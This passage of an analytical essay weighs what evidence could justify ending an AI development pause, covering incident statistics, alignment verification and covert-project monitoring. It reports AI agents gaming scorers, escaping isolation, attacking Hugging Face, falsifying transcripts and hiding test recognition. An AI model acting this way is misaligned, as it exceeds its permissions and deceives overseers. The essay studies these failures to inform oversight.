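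Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. If one company uses its lead to pause, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and a tightly enforced worldwide ban could last indefinitely because no one could continue AI development elsewhere. Unfortunately, that is also what makes a worldwide ban effective, so stronger protection against ending a pause too early leaves less outside pressure to end it at all.

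One of Bostrom's suggestions would avoid part of this problem. The United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle, and then resume. Both would have to agree again to prolong the suspension, whereas under the MIRI draft either could prolong the halt alone. The suspension would still have the weakness of any fixed time limit.

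## What years without a catastrophe can show

Each year without a catastrophe only slightly strengthens the case for ending a suspension of AI training. When the suspension is about to expire, people who want to resume training will point out that nothing terrible has happened, and this argument is tempting because anyone can check it.

### How much ten quiet years rule out

Suppose the yearly risk is constant at r. By the survival formula given earlier, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. A high risk makes a long quiet spell unlikely, so a quiet spell is evidence against high risks. A common rule in statistics is to reject any value of r that would have allowed such a spell less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives this test is

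r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is about 26%. If the yearly risk were that high, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. For longer periods, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of years.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk still allowed at 95% confidence |
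|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures are upper limits, and the real risk could be far lower. Decades without a catastrophe can refute the most alarming forecasts, but they can hardly distinguish a serious risk from an acceptable one. How much a person should change their mind also depends on what they believed before. Suppose somebody thinks that a yearly risk of 10%, close to Christiano's November figure, and one of 0.1% are equally likely. Ten years without a catastrophe should reduce their confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 26%, and thirty should reduce it to 4%. But if they are choosing between 1% and 0.1%, ten such years should only reduce their confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 48%.

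### Old years and new systems

All this assumes that the risk stays the same, which is reasonable for some dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies the method to natural disasters. Since *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, the paper concludes that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below one in 87,000. Counting the two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers this to one in 870,000, the benchmark mentioned earlier. Asteroids and volcanoes are probably no more dangerous now than they were then, so the long record still applies to them. The paper stresses that the record gives no similar bound for dangers our ancestors did not face.

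AI can change enough in a few years to make the record out of date. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. Humanity then has a 77% chance of getting through the first eight years, but faces a risk of about 26% in the ninth. Eight years without a catastrophe limit the average risk over that period, but not the risk in the year ahead. If only the systems of the past two years resemble those of the coming year, only those two years are useful evidence, and they allow a yearly risk of up to 78%.

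A moratorium would slow this change, so years without a catastrophe would provide more evidence about the systems that people were still allowed to use. That evidence would not cover the systems that developers would build once the moratorium ended, which was Finke's objection to the no-incident condition.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

Another possible problem is that people can only look back on years that somebody survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history look safer than it was. ("Anthropic" here refers to the effects of being an observer, not to the AI company.) In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting during some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does.

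If there were 1,000 planets in this position, the volcano would erupt on 500 of them, and people would survive on 50 of those. Nothing would happen on the other 500, so 550 planets would still have people. Only one in 11 of these would have an eruption in its past, but the true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, nobody alive would find evidence of one, however common they were. For such events, Ćirković and colleagues think people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They are mainly concerned with natural disasters, but the argument seems to apply equally to an AI catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

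The main reply is that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true risk would suggest. But he adds that people are more likely to have survived if the risk is low, and that the two effects cancel out. In the earlier choice between a 10% and a 0.1% risk a year, 349 of 1,000 higher-risk worlds would get through ten years, compared with 990 of 1,000 lower-risk worlds. All the survivors see no catastrophe in their past, but about three-quarters of them live in lower-risk worlds.

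Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, while people on Earth could not. But both know the same facts about Earth's past, so they should draw the same conclusion about its risks. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute the argument's assumption that ordinary reasoning about chances still works when an event affects how many observers exist.

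The correction for survivorship may be small. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, it changes their limits on the extinction rate by no more than a factor of about two. If extinction were very likely each year, the species that survived to develop science would have done so early, and would look back on a short past. The correction becomes large only if observers need a long and nearly fixed time to appear. Survivorship should matter even less for AI, since people who could keep records existed before the danger began. The pace of change in AI is a much better reason to distrust years without a catastrophe.

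### Smaller incidents as a substitute

Since there are no existential catastrophes to count, people might count lesser failures. If one in 1,000 serious AI incidents turned into a catastrophe, 20 incidents a year would imply a yearly risk of about 2%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it probably changes, because the same misbehaviour can do more damage in a more capable system. A steady fall in incidents might still suggest that the danger was shrinking, if people counted the same thing in the same way each year.

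The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented incident so far. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the required method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

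OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026). Its staff had already missed weeks of collusion that spring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff discovered one escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing.

The investigators could not see everything either. OpenAI chose the dates they examined, and those dates excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the team found were all small and easy to spot, but METR notes that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace. The team also had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. If these gaps remain in a case that experts studied so closely,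 a simple list of incidents will miss a good deal more.

### The counts available in 2026

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most occurred in May or June, the earliest in January and the latest on 6 October, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The number of known cases falls steeply after early summer. Some of the fall may be real, because OpenAI has since stopped models from using the live internet during training and testing. But it often found out about incidents months later. The four cases it added in October were all from June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. More incidents from the autumn may come to light in the same way.

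In September, OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The six cases it released that month were the first under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. A difference in the number of cases disclosed before and after September would therefore partly reflect these changes in reporting.

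Databases that cover several companies have other biases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its own models and only three from OpenAI, so publishing more can make a company look more dangerous. METR took another 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of a larger set that included more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. A lower threshold would have produced a much longer list. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

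It is unclear what counts as one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor, which classifies incidents from news articles, has a single entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), that covers breaches at several companies. Another database might list each breach separately, or each of the 700 agents. The count that Finke cites consists mostly of misuse by malicious people, so it could fall because the police caught more criminals, even if the danger from AI acting on its own stayed the same.

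### Why the number of reports changes

Companies have a lot of freedom in what they report. OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki episode described earlier because it thought it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*), and outside researchers made it public. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into either category.

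Outside investigators can also feel pressure to be tactful. METR knew its report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents. It says this affected some judgement calls about the text, but it stands by its conclusions.

How much people use AI agents also matters. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarizes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts that users shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and the rate rose faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour. Growing public interest is therefore less likely to be the only cause of the rise, but growing use could still explain it. If incidents double while use grows tenfold, incidents per hour of use fall by 80%, but the world still faces twice as many incidents. Anyone deciding whether to declare the acute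 period over would have to consider both the rate per hour and the total.

Staged experiments complicate the count further. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that many of the most alarming examples come from tests in which researchers give a model a goal and then, for instance, threaten to shut it down. These experiments can show what a model might do, but the number of alarming results depends on how many experiments researchers run. METR leaves them out of its database. The distinction between staged experiments and real incidents is not always clear. The Hugging Face attack did real damage, but it began in a test whose impossible tasks helped cause it. Removing those tasks might prevent similar attacks without making the agents less willing to cheat.

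### What would explain a fall

Reported incidents could fall because AI systems had become safer, because companies were reporting less, or because the systems had become better at hiding what they do. The last explanation is the most worrying because it would look like progress. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that an automatic grader that fails to detect cheating ends up rewarding it, which makes the same kind of cheating more likely. Training could then remove the misbehaviour that developers notice and strengthen the rest.

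Monitors may also be losing a useful source of evidence, the reasoning that many models write down before they act. According to Fortune, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. A monitor that relied on this reasoning could flag fewer cases even if the model behaved no better. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". If Cotra is right, a catastrophe could follow a period with few visible incidents.

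Several kinds of data would help to separate the explanations.

| Possible reason for the fall | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| AI systems are safer | Incidents per million hours of use, for similar tasks and similar access to outside systems |
| People give AI fewer chances to cause harm | Records of how much people use agents, for what, and with what access |
| Companies report less | Complete internal logs that outside auditors can compare with the published cases |
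| AI systems hide more | The share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that monitors catch, and new searches of old logs with better tools |

Planted cases show how much the monitors miss. Suppose monitors catch 90 of 100 planted cases one year and 45 of 100 the next, while the real incidents they find fall from 90 to 45. The best estimate is that about 100 real incidents occurred each year and only detection got worse. This works only if the planted cases are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure because AI may hide things in ways people have not thought of.

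Two teams could also search the same logs independently. If one finds 40 incidents and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's cases. It has therefore probably found about half of all cases, which would make the total about 60. Together the teams found 50 different cases, so about ten are still missing. This estimate would be too low if some incidents were hidden from both teams for the same reason.

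METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious ones, The Decoder reports. The investigators would ask what motivated the misbehaviour and how training produced those motives. Developers could then try to remove the cause and test whether it was gone. If they believed they had removed the motive behind the July attack, for example, they could give new agents impossible tasks again in a securely isolated system. Agents that admitted they could not finish would be better evidence of progress than a year in which nobody gave them such tasks.

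## Whether alignment can be verified well enough

Giving new agents impossible tasks would test for one known fault in one generation of AI systems. Declaring the acute risk period over would require evidence about every fault that matters, in current systems and their successors. A company about to release a model only has to show that this model is safe enough to deploy, which is easier, and it can restrict how people use the model if it has doubts. Alignment research could end the acute period only by showing that developers can align any model that anyone will build, but most of the evidence so far concerns single models.

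### What tests of behaviour can show

The most direct evidence comes from putting a model in a situation and recording what it does. Anthropic does this before each release, but its audits gave no warning of the four incidents it assessed in September 2026. In each case, Anthropic had set a Claude model the hacking exercise of finding a secret on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model broke into real systems.

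The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic's researchers later replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they made the surroundings look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when they removed all doubt that the surroundings were real.

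Claude Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it engaged with the company's real website 69% of the time. More evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice forbidding access cut it to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero, so a test with clear prohibitions would have made Opus 4.7 look safe.

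A single instance of good behaviour can also be misleading. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack once it worked out that the target was real. When the researchers replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5% of the replays.

Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, along with coding tasks that a model cannot finish without trying to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved, with older models first.

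| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two tests rank the models differently, so good behaviour in one kind of situation is weak evidence about how a model will behave in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs, more often than five of the other seven models.

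Anthropic warns that these rates are not predictions, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. They seem rare. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the original four, a rate of about one in 120 million. A model can have a very low average failure rate and still fail most of the time in some unusual situation, and testers will measure that situation only if they think of it.

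### Models that recognize tests

Test results are harder to interpret if an AI system can tell a test from real use. Bostrom's model of repeated safety tests assumes that a dangerous system cannot, but current systems sometimes can. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in one evaluation. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal pattern that accompanied its recognition of tests, the score rose to 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this work as an example of a simple method that was more useful than complicated ones.

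A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its written output did not mention this. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the same method detected test recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations. Developers therefore cannot assume that their tests look like real use, although the 26% does not measure deception, because a coding problem offers little temptation to misbehave.

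The incidents of 2026 suggest that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In every recreated hacking run in which a model did severe harm, the model had written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Some of these models might behave better in a situation they believed was real, while a model that behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested would behave worse. A failure rate measured in a simulation could therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

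Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, goes further than a fixed test because the testers search for failures. For example, they look for jailbreaks that get past the filters blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find at least as many of these by its own methods as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme did, and met that goal in October 2026. Testers can tell when they have found a jailbreak because the model gives the harmful answer. Hidden misalignment is harder to search for, since the testers have to create a situation that would bring it out without knowing what it is.

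Researchers can at least check that their search would find a fault they know about. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and tested the eight models in the table, none of which carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring carried it out in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can detect the fault, so the other models' results are some evidence that they don't have it. However, capable models can sometimes get past the oversight meant to catch them, so a model that a monitor has never flagged may still have misbehaved.

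### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, which could in principle reveal a dangerous goal before the model acts on it. In 2025 Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track, with a real chance of success. By the end of that year Nanda's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models, in favour of work that it could check against practical problems. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

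Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one of the newer methods on Opus 4.6. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe the list in ordinary words, and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the same information. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other means.

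Tools like this can already catch some problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they game their scoring instead of doing the task, and the company has built detectors that pick it up in real time. Researchers can train such a detector because they have many examples of reward hacking, but they would have no examples of a harmful goal that nobody has seen yet.

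It is harder to determine what Mythos 5 took to be true during its attack. Anthropic's internal analysis produced only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Lindsey judges that his team's tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Yet developers need them more than before, because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

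Interpretability is more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. Researchers who find and confirm a harmful goal have a strong reason to withhold the model. Finding none is reassuring only to the extent that they can reliably detect such goals, and nobody has measured that ability on systems far more capable than today's.

### Proofs and long records

A formal proof would give more certainty than any test. Finke explains that the programme proposed by Tegmark and Omohundro could conceivably rule out harmful output, or put a mathematical limit on its probability. But somebody must still choose the requirements. To rule out what Mythos 5 did, they would have to define precisely what counts as a malicious package and which systems the model may enter. The proof would also have to hold even when the model had misjudged whether those systems were real.

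Proving things about the ordinary software around a model is more practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists among its results that language models are making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale. A proof that the exercise network had no route to the internet could have prevented all four incidents, if it covered the configuration in use. But the models would have been just as reckless, and nobody would have learned that they were.

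People trust aircraft partly because of their long record in service. The arithmetic used earlier for quiet years gives a rough idea of what such a record could show for AI. After a million uses without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. At a billion uses a year, that could mean 3,000 serious failures a year. Companies could collect much larger records, but a record belongs to a particular model, and companies replace their models within months. In September Mythos 5.1 was among Anthropic's newest models, and by early December Lindsey was writing about its successor. A record also doesn't show what a system would do with opportunities it never had, such as a realistic chance to take control of the company that built it.

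### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a coding agent will not sabotage a manufacturer's products. Narrower claims support it, for example that the agent shows no such tendency in tests, that reviewers would notice harmful code, and that the manufacturer could withdraw the agent in time. Whoever writes the case gives evidence for each claim and looks for ways the argument could fail even if the evidence is correct.

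Combined checks can be much stronger than any one of them if they fail independently. Suppose that tests miss 10% of dangerous models, monitoring of internal activity misses 20%, and human review misses 10%. If these failures are unrelated, only 0.2% of dangerous models get past all three. But a model that is good at recognizing tests may also be good at writing code that looks harmless. In the worst case, every dangerous model that the tests miss also gets past the other two checks, and the combination misses 10%, the same as the tests alone.

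Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried out a method for safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use, on a fictional company that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants an AI agent to write their code. They point out that a good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, but that this no longer follows when people work under time pressure and AI drafts the documents. They would therefore test whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They designed such tests but had not yet given them to anyone.

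They also found that the fictional company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which developers do not currently offer their customers. Moving from everyday reliability to aviation-level reliability would take far more rigour and evidence. Somebody independent would have to check all this. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills for a strong auditing regime like the one proposed in Massachusetts.

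### Whether the evidence carries over to stronger systems

Even a sound safety case covers only one system in one use, and a more capable successor may have faults that the earlier system lacked. For example, Anthropic scored its models from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that stands in the way of its task. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Somebody who had studied only Mythos Preview would have been too optimistic about Mythos 5.

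Part of the reason seems to be a choice Anthropic made in training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and is now fairly confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. Its tests had been too coarse to show how much the choice mattered.

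After the incidents, Anthropic could recreate the conditions, study the causes and test newer models. Developers can work this way only as long as people survive each failure and stay in control. The first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from it.

Optimists reply that developers can approach that level gradually. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, its failures should be only a little worse, and people can correct them while the damage is still limited. Each well-behaved model can also help researchers study and train the next. The incident assessment gives this view some support. Biased reasoning had fallen in the newest models before Anthropic began tracking it closely, so general improvements in training appear to have reduced a problem nobody was targeting. Anthropic believes that current training methods can probably fix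 the specific faults behind the incidents. AI also does some of the checking already. In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had picked out, far more than people could have read.

Help from AI provides assurance only if people can tell when it has gone wrong. Anthropic's original search also relied on AI agents, and it overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Barrett and colleagues doubt any plan to have AI solve AI safety unless it also gives human decision-makers the understanding they need. A computer can check an AI-written mathematical proof, but no such check exists for an argument that a new model is safe, and people may find a subtly wrong argument as convincing as a correct one.

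MIRI replies to the optimists that developers have not yet solved much easier problems. Scher and colleagues point to models that give in to jailbreaks, exploit unintended solutions and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. If they are also right that the hardest problems arise past the point where people could recover from a failure, small steps help less than they seem to, because one of them would still pass that point, and nobody can practise beyond it.

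The two sides disagree mainly about how closely the faults of stronger systems will resemble those of weaker ones. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 shows that developers can correct a fault they have seen, but not that they can predict a new one. Anthropic itself calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved technical challenge.

One company's success at alignment would not show that other developers' models were aligned. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, which is a good reason to deploy those models with the filters on, but another developer could train an equally capable model and leave the filters off. To end the acute period, an alignment method would have to work on other developers' systems and have so few drawbacks that nobody gained by skipping it. The history of Mythos 5 is discouraging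 because a company that wanted to be careful dropped some of its alignment training, partly to make the model more pleasant to use.

### What would settle the matter

A large blind trial would help. An independent team could prepare 600 models, half of them with hidden harmful goals of many different kinds, and give them to auditors who did not know which were which. If the auditors found all 300 harmful models, we could be 95% confident that the auditors would miss fewer than about 1% of such models. The auditors would also have to clear most of the other 300, because they could catch every harmful model by flagging all 600. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have taken a small step in this direction by showing that AI agents equipped with their tool investigated an intentionally misaligned model better than agents without it.

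Planted goals, like planted incidents, may be easier to find than real ones. Before training a more capable model, developers could address this by publishing predictions of how it will behave in situations that outsiders will choose afterwards. If the predictions held for several generations, including some large jumps in ability, researchers would have good evidence that they understood why alignment carries over to more capable models. Other developers would need to get the same results using the published methods on different kinds of systems.

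All these trials would take place on systems whose failures people could survive, so applying the results to more dangerous systems would still require a theory of why they carry over. Without one, good results could justify deploying a particular model or taking a cautious next step, but not declaring the acute period over. It is much easier to show that auditing is inadequate, because a single serious fault in a system that auditors have cleared is enough. Mythos 5 had such a fault, which showed that the methods in use in mid-2026 were inadequate.

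## Whether anyone can rule out secret development

Even if every known company adopted an alignment method that worked, a covert project, meaning one hidden from the bodies meant to monitor AI development, could still build a dangerous system without using that method. A government that declares the acute risk period over is therefore also claiming that no such project exists, or that any project still hidden is too small to matter.

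The claim that no one is secretly developing a frontier model is easier to test than it sounds, because training one takes thousands of specialized chips, a lot of electricity and a skilled staff, all of which leave traces.

### What searchers would look for

MIRI's draft treaty describes in detail how such a search would work. Besides banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, it would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would check that these use only permitted methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. To make these limits enforceable, Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than 16 "H100-equivalents" to keep them at a monitored site. (One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many organizations besides the big AI companies.

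The search would begin by requiring owners to declare their chips. The authorities would compare these declarations with several years of sales records from chipmakers, server companies and distributors, and would probably visit any buyer who appears in the records but has declared nothing. Scher and colleagues think this would provide some assurance even against classified government programmes, which have probably bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point.

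Large sites are also hard to hide physically. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much power as a city. Satellite images can show the transmission lines and substations, and infrared images show the waste heat. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might visit each one to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre.

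The table gives the draft's figures for clusters of different sizes. The last two columns show how useful its authors think two of the methods would be for checking on another country.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it | Satellites and aircraft | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
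| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Little use | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little use | Somewhat useful |

The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run, except for the very largest clusters. The schedule would be much less effective against a government that had hidden a stockpile before it signed.

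A covert project could also train a new model inside a declared data centre, on chips that the owner says are only running old ones. Ideally, tamper-proof devices on the chips would detect this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends security cameras, and checks of building plans like those that nuclear inspectors make, so that nobody can add a hidden room full of chips. It also considers a project spread across many small clusters. Satellites would miss it, but the chips' chain of custody could still expose it, as could one of the many accomplices it would probably need.

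People may be the best source of information about projects too small to see from above. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview many of them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The draft would also protect whistleblowers by voiding any contract that forbids them to speak and offering asylum to them and their families. These measures should work best if people inside a covert project are afraid of what they are building. They would work less well against a few researchers trying an entirely different approach to AI on ordinary computers, a case Scher and colleagues admit intelligence agencies might miss.

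The design is weakest after somebody becomes suspicious. Once the treaty's Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours. But the United States and China must both agree to the inspection, so each could veto one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. A veto would look suspicious, but a government might also use one to protect a military base where no secret AI development is taking place.

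The draft also allows only 20 such inspections a year in each country. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, track more than 1,000 data centres in China. If just 2% of them aroused suspicion for innocent reasons in a given year, inspecting them would use up that year's allowance.

### What clean years would show

Suppose that monitors search for a year and find nothing. How much this proves depends on how likely a covert project was to begin with and how likely the monitors were to find it. Let p be the initial probability that a project exists, and m the chance that monitors miss an existing project in any one year. After n years without a discovery, the probability that a project exists is

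p × mⁿ / (p × mⁿ + 1 − p).

If the initial probability of a covert project is 20% and monitors have a 70% chance of detecting one each year, then m, the yearly chance of missing it, is 30%. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 200 have a covert project and 800 do not. In the first year, monitors expose 140 of the projects and miss 60. That leaves 860 worlds where monitors have found nothing, and 60 of them, or 7%, have a covert project. After three years without a detection, the probability of a covert project falls to 0.7%.

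This is much faster progress than years without a catastrophe can provide, because monitors probably would have found a project if there were one. But the calculation assumes that every year brings a new chance of detection. Some projects might be undetectable, for example because they use chips that no record covers. If there is a 5% chance that monitoring cannot detect a project, ten of the 200 projects will never be found. Ten out of 810 is about 1.2%, and the probability cannot fall below that, however many years pass without a detection.

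| Clean years | Monitoring can see any project | 5% chance that monitoring is blind to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 1.3% |
| 10 | Practically 0% | 1.2% |

If the monitors' methods may have a blind spot, nearly all the benefit of searching comes in the first five years. After that, monitors would do better to look for gaps in their methods than to repeat the same search.

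The 5% may also be too low. A government that is considering cheating will study the monitoring system first, and it is most likely to go ahead if it thinks it has found a gap. The projects that go ahead would therefore be harder to detect than the average project that governments consider. If a quarter of them were invisible to monitoring, the probability that a secret project exists could never fall below about 6%.

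New projects can also start. If there were a 2% chance each year that somebody began one, the probability that a covert project exists would level off at about 0.9%, even if the search had no blind spots. A declaration therefore has to rest on an ongoing search.

### The target gets smaller

Monitors may also become worse at finding projects over time, because a dangerous project may need less and less equipment. The draft's authors work with the estimate, mentioned earlier, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. It falls a hundredfold when 3ᵗ = 100, which gives

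t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

A result that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would then take 10²² FLOP, and the draft requires neither approval nor monitoring below that level. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone may keep outside a monitored site, would take two years to complete the original run but only about a week to complete the later one.

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Suppose, for illustration, that today it would take 100,000 H100s running for four months. At the threefold rate, after 4.2 years 1,000 chips could do the job in the same time, and satellites would no longer be very useful for finding them. After 8.4 years ten chips would be enough, which is within the draft's limit.

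The draft's research ban is meant to prevent this, but it would have to cover data as well as algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, so a ban on new algorithms alone would not stop the larger source of progress.

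Their results also suggest that the target shrinks more slowly for small projects. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold drop takes a little over seven years. One likely reason for the slower pace is that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves almost nothing in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A covert project with a few hundred chips might therefore gain much less from recent research than a large company does.

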